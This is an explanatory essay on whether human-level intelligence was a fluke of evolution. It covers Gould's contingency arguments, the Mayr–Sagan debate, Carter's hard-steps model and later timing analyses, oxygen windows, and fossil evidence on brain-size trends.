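# Is human intelligence an accident of evolution, and what follows if it is?

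## What the claim says and what "contingent" means

Human intelligence is the general ability to learn, reason, plan and communicate that has let one species build a technological civilization. It arose in a single lineage of African apes, mostly within the last three million years, at the very end of almost four billion years of life on Earth. Biologists have disagreed since Darwin's day about whether something like it was bound to turn up eventually or whether it was a fluke. The question matters to anyone guessing how common intelligent life is in the universe. It also comes up in an argument about the future, which starts from the accidents of human evolution and ends with minds greater than human ones. In steps, the argument goes like this:

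1. Human-level intelligence arose on Earth through events that could have gone otherwise.
2. That intelligence is the main source of human control over the environment.
3. Biology set the limits of human intelligence, and other kinds of mind need not share them.
4. Technology free of those limits could therefore produce minds that exceed ours.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on step 3 and on the unlisted assumption that people can build a general mind at all. Step 2 explains why the conclusion matters. If intelligence gave humans their power over their surroundings, a more intelligent mind might have more power, but if that power came from somewhere else, such a mind might change little. Step 4 doesn't depend on step 1, which may even be evidence against it. If intelligence took a long run of luck to evolve, it may be hard to make, and engineers may fail at it as nearly every lineage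 of animals did. But if its limits are also accidents, set by, say, how much food an ape could find to fuel its brain, then anyone who does manage to build a mind may have little trouble improving on ours.

Both could be true, since starting a mind and improving one are different tasks. Rarity in evolution is also a poor guide to difficulty in engineering. Powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but people first achieved it in an aeroplane only in 1903. No animal has evolved a wheel on an axle, though carpenters were making them thousands of years ago. Some writers argue that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too, but the strength of that argument depends on how much luck was involved.

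*Contingency of origin* is the claim that human-level intelligence might easily not have evolved, because it depended on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. *Contingency of limits* is the claim that biological history set the speed, size and capacity of human minds, so that other kinds of mind could exceed them. Neither entails the other. Intelligence might be almost certain to evolve in any long-lived biosphere, yet stop increasing everywhere at the point where a bigger brain uses more food than it helps obtain. Or it might be so unlikely that it evolves only once in a galaxy, and still be close to the best any physical system can do.

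### What would have to happen again

How likely intelligence was to evolve depends on what counts as the same outcome. The narrowest outcome is *Homo sapiens*, a single species with its own anatomy and ancestry. Human-level intelligence in any species is a much broader one, which a descendant of octopuses or dinosaurs could meet. Technological civilization is a further step, since a species can be intelligent for a long time without it. Writers often switch between these outcomes. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued from the timing of human origins that intelligence is rare, wrote variously of civilization, intelligent observers and intelligent life. They add that "intelligence" has no standard definition. Even so, they can argue that the evolution of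 humans or something analogous was fairly probable while denying that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable.

Even in humans, intelligence did not lead quickly or reliably to advanced technology. The biologist Ernst Mayr dated the modern human cortex to about 300,000 years ago and counted at least 20 civilizations, all within the last 10,000 years. By those figures, about 97 percent of the time since the modern cortex appeared had passed before the first civilization, and only one of the 20 built radio transmitters.

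The answer depends partly on whether the question is about intelligence or technology. The evolutionary biologist Edward O. Wilson held that a technological species must first have four adaptations: life on land, a large body, grasping hands, and a diet of meat followed by the control of fire. The anthropologist Cadell Last, in Scientific American's *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition*, agrees that a tiny animal could hardly house a human-sized brain and that some grasping organ seems necessary, though a tentacle might serve. He doubts the rest, because with only one technological species to study, nobody can tell which adaptations are universal requirements and which are particular to human evolution. Two of Wilson's four, land and fire, are requirements for technology rather than intelligence, since a dolphin could be extremely clever without either.

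### Replaying life's tape

The best-known argument for contingency of origin is a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he described the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed that preserves a great variety of animals from the Cambrian period, roughly 500 million years ago. Most of their body plans left no descendants. One lineage that survived was that of *Pikaia*, a small swimming creature that Gould took to be the first known chordate (the group that includes vertebrates) and possibly an ancestor of humans. Gould suspected that it survived through luck rather than because it was better built. If the tape of life were rewound to the Burgess animals and replayed, a different set might survive, and there might be no vertebrates. Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* quotes a passage in which he called the chance of anything like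 human intelligence on the replay "vanishingly small".

That is a claim about intelligence in general, and Gould did not hold it consistently. *SETI in vivo* (2017), a paper on whether an earlier civilization seeded life on Earth, cites a 1985 essay in which he accepted intelligence as a niche that evolution could fill but was unsure what form the occupant would take. He had also signed a 1982 petition supporting the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

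Gould used "contingent" for two ideas, which the philosopher John Beatty separated in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). One is unpredictability, meaning that evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point. For example, two identical populations might live in identical environments. By chance, a useful mutation in one gene appears first in one population, and a useful mutation in another gene appears first in the other. Selection spreads both. But how useful the next mutation is depends on the genes already present, so the same mutation may now help one population more than the other, and the two can diverge further. No one could have predicted from the original populations or their environments which population would go which way.

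Beatty's other sense is causal dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on particular earlier states. His example is the whale, which has no legs, like a fish, but descends from four-legged animals and still has a small pelvis that selection has not removed. He contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim and whose position doesn't show where it started. If intelligence were like the marble, it would hardly matter which animals survived the Cambrian.

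An outcome is contingent in both senses when earlier events were necessary for it but did not guarantee it, as in Gould's *Pikaia* story. Gould made the distinction less clear by sometimes describing a replay from an identical start and sometimes one with an early event slightly altered. Beatty's later essay *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required* argues that the replay should start from identical conditions. Removing *Pikaia* before the replay would show that vertebrates needed it, but not whether its survival was luck, which was Gould's question.

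Other philosophers have asked where the contingency comes from. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, point out that natural selection can make outcomes depend on history, so showing that evolution is contingent does not show that selection explains it poorly. They also report Russell Powell's suggestion that a pattern may be unpredictable relative to one set of processes, such as selection within populations, without being unpredictable in every respect. Kim Sterelny calls a history fragile if small changes would have diverted it, and robust if it would have come out much the same despite them.

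Causal dependence is easy to show for humans. If the asteroid that ended the age of dinosaurs had missed, *Homo sapiens* would very probably not exist. The same conclusion doesn't follow for human-level intelligence, because another lineage might have evolved it in a different way. Showing that intelligence was a fluke also requires ruling out those other ways, which is much harder.

### What one planet's history can show

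Natural selection cannot favor a trait for benefits it will bring only in the distant future. McConwell and Currie reduce the process to three ingredients: members of a population differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. At each stage, a bigger brain had to bring immediate benefits that outweighed its drawbacks, or come along with another trait that did. It could not be favored because it would one day make astronomy possible. Early evolutionists often believed that evolution had a built-in direction, but according to a chapter in the conference volume *Life In The Universe*, everything biologists have since learned contradicts the idea. An outcome can still be likely without being a goal, just as most rivers reach the sea without aiming for it.

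Convergence is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, and it is the main reason to think that some outcomes are robust. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, according to an estimate cited by Mills and colleagues. On four Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards have repeatedly evolved the same body types, including a short-legged form that lives on twigs and a longer-legged one that lives on trunks and the ground, although no species lives on more than one of the islands. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues from cases like these that something resembling humans was close to inevitable. But the lizards began as close relatives with much the same genes and development, so the repetition may reflect what they shared more than any general tendency in evolution. Biologists often call such repetition among close relatives parallelism, and a research outline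 published by the John Templeton Foundation criticizes the usual appeal to convergence for failing to distinguish the two. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* extends the objection to all eukaryotes, the branch of life whose cells have nuclei. Eyes, wings and complex multicellular bodies all evolved within this branch and may all draw on adaptations that arose with it. If so, all 40 or so origins of the eye depended on a single event that never recurred.

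An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because observers can gather evidence only where observers exist. If intelligence evolved on one in ten planets with life in one galaxy, and on one in ten billion in another, every intelligent species in either galaxy that studied its own past would find that each necessary step had succeeded, because otherwise it would not exist. The evolution of intelligence on Earth is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence commonly evolves. Philosophers dispute whether an observer's existence alone is still a reason to favor the first galaxy as its home. Repeated origins of a trait remain informative despite the bias if observers do not need the trait, or needed it to arise only once.

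### The dispute from Wallace to Sagan

The argument over human reasoning began with the two discoverers of natural selection. By 1869 Alfred Russel Wallace doubted that selection could account for the human mind. He argued that people in small hunting societies had brains about as large as those of European mathematicians but little use for abstract thought, and that selection cannot build a capacity before it is useful. He concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution. This dismayed Charles Darwin, who in *The Descent of Man* (1871) treated the difference between human and animal minds as one of degree. He suggested that powers such as forming general concepts might be incidental results of other faculties, which themselves owed much to language. Wallace badly underrated how much reasoning it takes to live by hunting, but his puzzle still has some force. If abstract reasoning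 came as a by-product, its arrival depended on what selection happened to favour for other reasons.

In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids*, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson (1964) assessed the chance of humanoids on other planets by multiplying four probabilities: that suitable planets exist, that life arises on them, that it evolves in a predictable way, and that it leads to humanoids. He judged the third exceedingly small and the fourth almost negligible. By "humanoid" he meant any natural organism with intelligence comparable to ours, whatever its anatomy. But his central argument was that duplicating *man* would require a planet to repeat Earth's history in all essentials for billions of years. This is a good argument that *Homo sapiens* is unlikely to evolve elsewhere, but it gives little reason to think that humanoids in Simpson's broader sense are unlikely too.

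The astronomer Carl Sagan pressed this objection against Mayr in 1995, in an exchange first published in the newsletter *Bioastronomy News*. *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996) reprints the exchange and is still one of the clearest statements of the two positions. Mayr argued from how rarely high intelligence has evolved. He estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have lived on Earth, and only one of them developed the intelligence to found a civilization. Useful adaptations such as eyes have evolved scores of times. He could think of only two reasons why high intelligence had not: selection does not favour it, or it is extraordinarily hard to acquire.

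Sagan answered that the search was for functional equivalents of humans, "any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes". Many routes might lead to such creatures, and even if each is unlikely, their combined probability could be substantial. He also accused Mayr of using Earth selectively. If one species in 50 billion succeeds and a planet produces 50 billion species, a planet like Earth should produce about one success. Sagan is right that Mayr's figure, taken at face value, does not make intelligence rare per planet, but it doesn't make it common either. The debate could only take place on a planet that had a success, and this selection effect undermines any inference from Earth's single success to other planets.

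Sagan also argued that because Western Europeans destroyed Aztec civilization, nobody can know whether the Aztecs would have built radio telescopes in the following centuries or millennia. More capable species may likewise eliminate rivals that would have caught up if left alone. An innovation may therefore appear only once because the first species to develop it outcompeted potential rivals.

Mayr was not persuaded by Sagan's remark that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". He replied that bacteria, fungi and plants had never become smart. This shows that intelligence does not benefit every living thing, which Sagan had no need to deny, but it leaves open how often intelligence benefits animals that already have nervous systems and limbs.

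Sagan and Mayr also disagreed about timing. Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet's early heavy bombardment eased. Sagan took this as a sign that life starts easily, though he admitted that he was extrapolating from a single example. He saw that the same reasoning would suggest that intelligence does not evolve easily, since it took almost four billion years more. He responded by imagining a curve on which the chance of a technological species reaches about 50 percent by five billion years and approaches certainty by ten, around stars that are old enough. He gave no derivation for the curve, and Mayr dismissed it as a physicist's way of thinking about evolution.

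## What the timing of human origins suggests

Brandon Carter had already made a more careful argument from the late arrival of intelligence, which Sagan tried to explain with his curve. In 1983 Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. He concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than its star lasts, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it evolved in time. If he was right, a handful of dates is enough to show that contingency of origin is true in a strong form.

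### Carter's argument

Carter's model, which Mills and colleagues review, uses three lengths of time. Earth was roughly 5 billion years old when humans appeared. The Sun will burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years in total, which Carter took as the time available for evolution. The third is how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth if nothing cut the process short. Biologists can't calculate this, so Carter asked what he could infer about it from the two known figures.

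The time intelligence typically takes to evolve could be much shorter than the Sun's life, say 100 million years. Observers would then usually live on a young planet, and our planet's age of 5 billion years would be strange. Carter dismissed this case because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for such a long delay.

The expected time for intelligence to evolve could also be about equal to the age of Earth. That fits the dates, but it requires a coincidence. The Sun's lifetime depends on its mass and on nuclear fusion, while the pace of evolution depends on mutation, population sizes and ecology. If these are unrelated, and the expected time could lie anywhere across twenty orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls in the same order of magnitude as the Sun's lifetime is about one in twenty. Carter would consider this case only if independent evidence turned up against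 the others.

The expected time could also be far longer than the Sun's life. Planets like Earth would then almost never produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so before their stars burned out. On those planets, observers would be at least as likely to appear late as early, so they should expect to find that much of the available time has passed, as humans do. This selection effect would explain the coincidence, but the explanation implies that intelligent life is extremely rare.

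The argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. A one-in-twenty coincidence is unlikely, but such coincidences do happen. Carter rejected a short expected time because he could not think of a cause of delay, but a geologist might be able to.

### The arithmetic of hard steps

Carter proposed that the expected time is so long because intelligence depends on one or more hard steps. A hard step is a transition that is necessary for intelligent life and whose expected waiting time is long compared with the time a planet stays habitable. His candidates in 1983 were the origin of the genetic code and a final advance in brain development. Easier steps don't affect the calculation much, because they happen soon after they become possible.

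If a hard step has the same small chance of happening in every million years, then over any period much shorter than its expected wait, the chance that it has happened is proportional to the time elapsed. If intelligence needs two such steps, the chance that both have happened grows as the square of the time, and with *n* steps it grows as *t*ⁿ. If the steps happen at rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the chance of completing all of them in order by time *t* is about λ₁λ₂…λₙ*t*ⁿ/*n*!. We divide by *n*! because only one of the *n*! possible orders is the required one.

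That chance is tiny for most planets. Among planets where every step happened within the habitability window, the period *T* during which the planet can support complex life, the chance of having finished by time *t* is the overall chance of finishing by *t* divided by the overall chance of finishing by *T*. The rates cancel, leaving (*t*/*T*)ⁿ, so the timing on these planets depends on the number of hard steps and hardly at all on how hard each one was. The steps are spread like *n* darts thrown at random along a line of length *T*. The darts cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1), which is both the average wait for each hard step and the average time left after the last one.

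In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used these results to devise tests against the fossil record. He imagines a person with one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. In the roughly one attempt in 10,000 that succeeds, the two easiest locks take nearly their usual time, about 35 seconds and four and a half minutes. The one-hour lock takes about 12 minutes, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks take about 14 minutes each, and about 14 minutes remain at the end. Someone who saw only the successful attempts could not tell that the 100-hour lock was ten times harder than the 10-hour lock.

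Carter thought that about half of the available time was left, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models shortened the window, because the brightening Sun will probably make Earth too hot for complex life, or starve plants of carbon dioxide, in something like a billion years. If 4.5 billion years have passed and 1.1 billion remain, *T* is 5.6 billion years, and the model gives these figures:

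| Number of hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 22% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |

For seven hard steps, the last column is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 0.22, so at least as much time as we have left would remain a little more than one time in five. Four steps give an average closest to our remaining time, but one number from one planet rules out very little. Even a single hard step would leave 1.1 billion years or less in one case out of five. Published estimates vary accordingly. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) lists a best fit of four by Andrew Watson, five or six by Carter in 2008, and a range by David Waltham that runs up to 12.

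The spacing of past events offers another check. Mills and colleagues took the five candidates that writers name most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. They count this rough evenness in the model's favor, but it is weaker support than it seems, because events that happen by chance are not usually evenly spaced. With five hard steps, the gaps should typically vary by about 0.7 or 0.8 billion years, so the candidates are more regular than the model predicts. That may be due to which events people choose to list, or it may be a sign that something other than chance determined the timing.

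The model also weakens Sagan's inference from the early appearance of life. If four hard steps all occur within a window of 5.2 billion years, the first falls in the opening 400 million years about 27 percent of the time. Life could therefore have begun early even if its origin was extremely improbable, as long as the later steps were hard too.

The same reasoning limits how many hard steps can be recent. The human and chimpanzee lineages split perhaps seven million years ago. The final hard step may well have come after that, because observers appear soon after it, whenever it happens. A second hard step in the same period is unlikely. If there were seven hard steps, the first six fell at random over some 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them landed in the last seven million is about 1 percent. Upright walking, control of fire and language therefore can't plausibly all have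 been hard steps. On this model, at most about one of the changes since the split was hard, and the rest must have been easy once they became possible.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, loosen that limit by letting catastrophes undo steps life has already taken. If disasters hit complex life harder than simple life, the hard steps in a successful history cluster toward the present, because the fragile later ones have to follow one another before the next disaster. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that the growth of complexity over the past 500 million years could include hard steps that earlier work overlooked. For two of them to fall within the last seven million years, though, the setbacks would have to be very frequent.

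### Estimating how hard the steps were

Carter's model assumes that the steps were hard and is used to estimate how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the number of transitions and used their dates to estimate the expected wait for each. The four transitions, with the dates used in their main calculation, were the origin of life (by 3.8 billion years ago), cells with nuclei (by 1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (by 1.2 billion), and human intelligence and language (roughly the present). The calculation also assumes that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will stay habitable for another billion years.

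The analysis uses Bayes' rule, which starts from a spread of prior beliefs about the unknown waits and shifts weight toward the values that best predict the data. Usually, the fact that a step happened at all would count against a very long expected wait. But observers can see only histories in which every step happened in time, so the calculation divides by the probability of such a history. For a single step, a short expected wait then predicts that the step came early. As the expected wait grows, the prediction flattens out until every date in the window is equally likely, so expected waits of a trillion years and a trillion trillion years predict the same fossil record.

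The dates can therefore rule out easy steps but not extremely hard ones. If a step took a billion years, its expected wait was almost certainly more than 100 million years, but the record doesn't rule out an expected wait of a quadrillion years or more.

To express ignorance of even the order of magnitude of the transition times, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave equal prior weight to each factor of ten between roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁹ years. With two transitions, over 90 percent of the posterior probability fell on rates that gave Earth less than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence in time. With three or four transitions, over 99 percent did. In their main case, which had three transitions, about 94 percent fell on rates that gave Earth less than a one in a trillion chance. They conclude that humans may be alone in the observable universe if intelligence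 elsewhere needs similar transitions.

Before any dates were included, the four-transition priors already put 82 percent of the probability on intelligence having less than a 1 percent chance of arising. Adding the dates from the fossil record raised that to 99.97 percent, mostly by ruling out combinations in which every step was quick. How far below 1 percent the chance might be depends almost entirely on the ceiling of 10¹⁹ years for expected waits, which is not based on evidence. The paper acknowledges this and calculates that, with three transitions, the ceiling would have to be about 6 billion years to give even odds that intelligence had better than a 10 percent chance, which comes close to assuming that there were no hard steps.

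Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend the high ceiling by arguing that a transition may need many separate elements at once. If it needs a particular setting of 40 yes-or-no elements, blind search finds it about once in a trillion tries. They compare this to a protein chain trying out its possible shapes at random, which would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has shaped them so that each partial fold leads toward the next, but the researchers reply that there was no evolution to do this before life began. That is a good reason to take long waits seriously for the origin of life, but a much weaker one for intelligence, since selection had brains to work on for hundreds of millions of years. They suggest that recursive language might have required a chance combination of genes that brought no benefit separately, but they also cite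 researchers who think that selection built language gradually, as it did the eye.

Several discoveries would overturn the result, including a second, independent origin of a supposedly hard transition, such as a form of life unrelated to all the rest, or evidence that life began within about 5 million years of Earth's becoming habitable. Older fossils alone wouldn't be enough, since even nucleated cells 3 billion years old would be compatible with an expected wait of over a trillion years. The result also assumes that the existence of observers is not in itself evidence that observers are common, and it reverses under the rival Self-Indication Assumption.

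The model also yields a prediction about other stars. A typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years. Because the chance of success grows as *t*ⁿ, a planet with 200 times as long to evolve intelligence would have 40,000 times the chance if there were two hard steps, and over a billion times the chance if there were four. Nearly all observers should then live around red dwarfs, but humans do not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that red dwarf planets must be less suitable for complex life by a factor of more than 10,000, perhaps because of stellar flares or because one side always faces the star. Astronomers may be able to test this inference even if they never find alien life.

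### Windows in the environment

In a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues challenge Carter's argument by returning to the case he dismissed first. Carter couldn't think of a reason for a long delay, but he had treated Earth as an unchanging planet on which evolution could have produced observers at any time. For most of its history, Earth would have killed a human within minutes. Mills and colleagues propose that each major step had its own habitability window and happened fairly soon after conditions allowed. Humans would then be late because their window opened late, and there may have been no hard steps at all.

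Oxygen is their main example. Photosynthesis is the only large source of it, and the air held almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. The level then probably stayed at a few percent of today's or less for well over a billion years. It settled near the modern level only about 420 to 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history had passed.

They compare this record with what each kind of life needs:

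- **Cells with nuclei** needed perhaps 0.001 to 0.4 percent of the present level, for respiration and for making steroids. The first great rise in oxygen supplied that much.
- **Animals** need roughly 0.1 to 1 percent. Some reconstructions have the atmosphere passing this level hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, and others only around the time that animals began.
- **People** need 53 to 59 percent, judging from the highest permanent settlements on mountains. The air may have reached this briefly before, but it did so reliably only from about 420 to 400 million years ago.
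- **Open fires** need about 88 percent, so an industry based on burning fuel became possible at around the same time.

The oxygen level that humans need depends on the lungs and blood of one species, and an intelligent animal with a different body might manage on less. The limit for fire is more general, since it would apply to any species that wanted to smelt metal. The threshold for animals is the least certain. In a laboratory experiment described in the paper, clusters of yeast cells grew larger with no oxygen or with 72 percent of the present level, but stayed small at 27 percent. Low oxygen may therefore have held back the first multicellular bodies. But the ancestors of animals, unlike yeast, probably had beating hairs that could move water and oxygen around.

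Oxygen can't explain the timing of the two earliest steps, because life and photosynthesis both began without it. For the origin of life, Mills and colleagues point to the formation of oceans and the end of sterilizing meteorite impacts. The first chemical traces of life appeared between 200 and 800 million years later, depending on the dates used. For photosynthesis, they suggest that the early sea may have been hotter than 70°C, which is about the limit for the bacteria responsible. But in many climate models the early ocean is mild. If these models are right, something else must have delayed photosynthesis, such as a shortage of land and fresh water. The theory therefore has a clear explanation for the timing of the last three steps, but mostly just possible explanations for the first two.

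A window can explain why a step didn't happen earlier, but not how likely it was once it became possible. To rule out hard steps, Mills and colleagues must also show that the steps were probable once possible and that the windows open reliably. On the first point, they argue that a step can look unique for reasons other than improbability, for example because the first lineage to take it prevented others from doing so. On the second, they argue that oxygen was bound to build up eventually once photosynthesis existed, since some models produce the whole rise from the ordinary chemistry of rock, sea and life. If that is wrong, and most planets with life never build up much oxygen, then oxygen accumulation would itself be a hard step, though a geological one.

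Carter's coincidence also arises for oxygen. Its build-up took about 4 billion years, similar to the roughly 5.6 billion for which the Sun allows complex life, though it might have taken 40 million years or 400 billion. Mills and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether Earth was fast, slow or typical, and that other planets may have gone through the same changes much sooner. If Earth was slow, its observers arrived late by bad luck. If most planets are far slower than Earth, observers exist only on the fast ones, and Carter's selection effect applies to geology.

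They propose to test the hard-steps model by observing the atmospheres of rocky planets around other stars. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life will be rare. If life is easy but photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard, many planets should have life but no oxygen, like the early Earth, and few should have both. If there are no hard steps, all the stages should be common, and older planets should tend to be further along. These observations would test the earlier steps but tell us much less about intelligence, because an oxygen-rich atmosphere looks the same whether or not the planet has intelligent life. Testing that last step would require looking for signs of technology, which they predict will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. They say they have not falsified the hard-steps model and claim only to offer a testable alternative.

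### After the oxygen rose

The air had contained enough oxygen for people for some 400 million years before people appeared, so the obstacle during that time was something other than a lack of oxygen. That period is about a hundred times as long as the human lineage took to go from small-brained apes to *Homo sapiens*.

This doesn't mean that the final step was hard. If the window for humans opened 410 million years ago and closes in 1.1 billion, humans arrived about 27 percent of the way through it. Suppose that only one step was left when it opened. An expected wait of 40 million years makes the actual date more than 700 times less likely than an expected wait of a trillion years does. But an expected wait of 400 million years makes the date about 1.4 times as likely as a trillion does. From timing alone, we can tell that intelligence was slow to follow, but not whether most planets would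 complete the final step in time or almost none would.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. In one version of their model, land vertebrates can't evolve until oxygen is high enough, which they put at 800 million years ago, and intelligence can't evolve until there are vertebrates on land, 340 million years ago. This moved much more of the weight to fast rates, but over 60 percent stayed on rates that give intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance. The later oxygen date that Mills and colleagues prefer would cut the wait for land vertebrates from 460 million years to about 70 million, which should favor fast rates more. But no date for oxygen can remove the weight on very slow rates, because it comes from the high ceiling in the priors. On this point, the two groups disagree more about the priors than about the Earth's history.

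In an older paper, *Children of time*, Giovanni Mussini (2023) explains those 400 million years differently. He argues that the main control on intelligence since animals became widespread was the supply of evolutionary novelty, not the arrival of permissive conditions. He notes that the traits civilization seems to require, such as general problem-solving, complex social life, tool use and culture, are surprisingly young. He dates them to about the last 100 million years in every group of animals that has them, from monkeys to crows to octopuses. An environmental change that made these traits possible would have had to affect forests, grasslands and oceans alike. Global cooling is one suggestion, since large brains give off a lot of heat, but elephants and primates evolved their large brains in warm places.

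Mussini's explanation needs no trigger. In it, the intelligence of each lineage drifts up or down at random. Intelligence can't fall below zero but has no fixed ceiling, so the range widens over time and the most intelligent animals become more intelligent, even though the typical lineage has no tendency to improve. Random drift in a fixed number of lineages seems too slow to match the record. But if the number of lineages also grows exponentially, as he thinks it has, more and more of them can drift to high intelligence. Palaeontologists dispute that growth, and some hold that the number of species levels off as niches fill. Mussini accepts that if they are right, the recent burst of intelligence would need a special explanation.

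If he is right, the chance of human-level intelligence evolving in any given million years has been rising for half a billion years, whereas the hard-steps model assumes that it stays constant once the previous step is complete. A long wait would then show only that variety takes time to accumulate. Mussini also argues from timing that the final step was not hard. Clever, social, tool-using animals have existed for perhaps 100 million years, out of about 1,300 million for which Earth could support them. If the step from such animals to a technological species were hard, it should be equally likely to happen at any point in those 1,300 million years, and the chance of it happening in the first 100 million would be about 8 percent. That is moderate evidence that the step was not hard, though it relies on brain size as a measure of intelligence in extinct animals. Mussini accepts that earlier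 steps, such as the origin of life or of cells with nuclei, may have been as improbable as Carter's followers think.

His paper came out before that of Mills and colleagues, so it is not a reply to them. Both accounts could be partly right. Lack of oxygen would explain why no animal built a fire a billion years ago, and the slow accumulation of new kinds of animal would explain why none did 300 million years ago.

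In a more recent preprint, *The Role of Carbon Dioxide in the Evolution of Intelligence*, Ugo Bardi (2025) suggests that large brains could not evolve until carbon dioxide fell. A brain uses a lot of energy, so the body must supply it with oxygen and remove the carbon dioxide it produces. Removing carbon dioxide is easier when the air contains little of it. Bardi argues that low levels favored the large brains of the past 50 million years or so, and the rapid growth of human brains in the last few million. This would explain most of the later delay that oxygen leaves unexplained. But the climate was cooling and grasslands were spreading over much of the same period, so matching dates can't show which change mattered. Physiologists could test the idea more directly by measuring how well large-brained animals cope with the carbon dioxide levels that the dinosaurs breathed.

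## What the fossil record shows about trends toward intelligence

Mussini and Bardi both judge the intelligence of extinct animals by brain size, because fossils preserve little else that bears on it. Brains rot, but in mammals and birds the inside of the skull fits the brain closely. Sediment can fill the empty skull and harden into a cast of the cavity, called an endocast, and researchers can now make the same cast digitally from a scan. An endocast shows the brain's volume and the rough proportions of its outer parts, such as the olfactory bulbs, which process smell, but not how the neurons were connected. Reptile brains often fill only part of the skull, so estimates of brain size for most dinosaurs are less precise.

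Large animals have large brains for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Comparisons therefore usually rely on the encephalization quotient (EQ), which Harry Jerison introduced. EQ is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for an animal of its size. For mammals, Jerison's expected mass is about 0.12 times body mass to the power of two-thirds, with both masses in grams. That gives 194 grams for a 65-kilogram person. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, so the person's EQ is about 7, while the average living mammal has an EQ of 1.

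Relative brain size correlates with tool use, social life and problem-solving across many living animals, but it is a crude guide to intelligence. EQ depends on the exponent used, which some researchers set at three-quarters, and on body mass, which for a fossil animal is itself an estimate, often from a few bones. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver puts dolphins at about 8, level with humans, while Mussini puts them at 4 to 5. EQ also rises by 59 percent if a species' body shrinks by half and its brain stays the same size. Parrots reached high values partly by getting smaller. The highest EQ in the elephant family, about 4, belonged to a dwarf species that lived on Sicily half a million years ago, perhaps because its brain couldn't shrink any further and still work. A difference as small as that between 3 and 4 may therefore not reflect a difference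 in intelligence, though one between 0.2 and 4 probably does.

### Lineweaver's test

The astronomer Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in 1960, told Lineweaver that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily throughout evolution, even across mass extinctions. Lineweaver calls this view the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which other apes move into the niche humans have left. He thinks it rests on a misreading of Jerison's chart of EQ over the past 200 million years.

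Lineweaver's main objection is that Jerison chose to chart relative brain size because humans are extreme in it. Any extreme trait will seem to have been increasing if we trace it back through the ancestors of the species that has it. Lineweaver drew a similar chart of nose length relative to body length, and it rises toward elephants, but nobody concludes that evolution tends toward long noses. Jerison's chart also gives humans and dolphins a line each, while other single lines represent thousands of species whose brains stayed small.

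On the chart, most groups keep about the same EQ after they split from the human lineage. The exceptions are birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores. Lineweaver doesn't count these as independent evidence, because their common ancestors with humans already had a head, a small brain and genes that could adjust the brain's size. This parallelism objection is stronger against dolphins, which split from the human lineage about 85 million years ago, than against birds, which split about 310 million years ago. It is weakest against octopuses because, as Mussini points out, their common ancestor with vertebrates probably had no brain.

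The chart is also out of date for monkeys. It shows their relative brain size staying flat after their split from the human lineage, but later endocast studies that Mussini reviews show it rising separately in the monkeys of the Americas and in those of Africa and Asia.

Lineweaver tests for convergence by comparing separate continents. He argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, animals on each continent should have moved into the intelligence niche, and we can't name any that did. That is true if human-like intelligence means the ability to build a radio telescope, as he defines it. It is less clear that no animals moved in that direction. Monkeys reached South America at least 36 million years ago, when it was an island, and some of their descendants now have relative brain sizes in the same range as most apes. Capuchins there crack food with stones, learn the technique from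 one another, and walk upright to carry the stones across open country, while Australia's native mammals have done nothing comparable.

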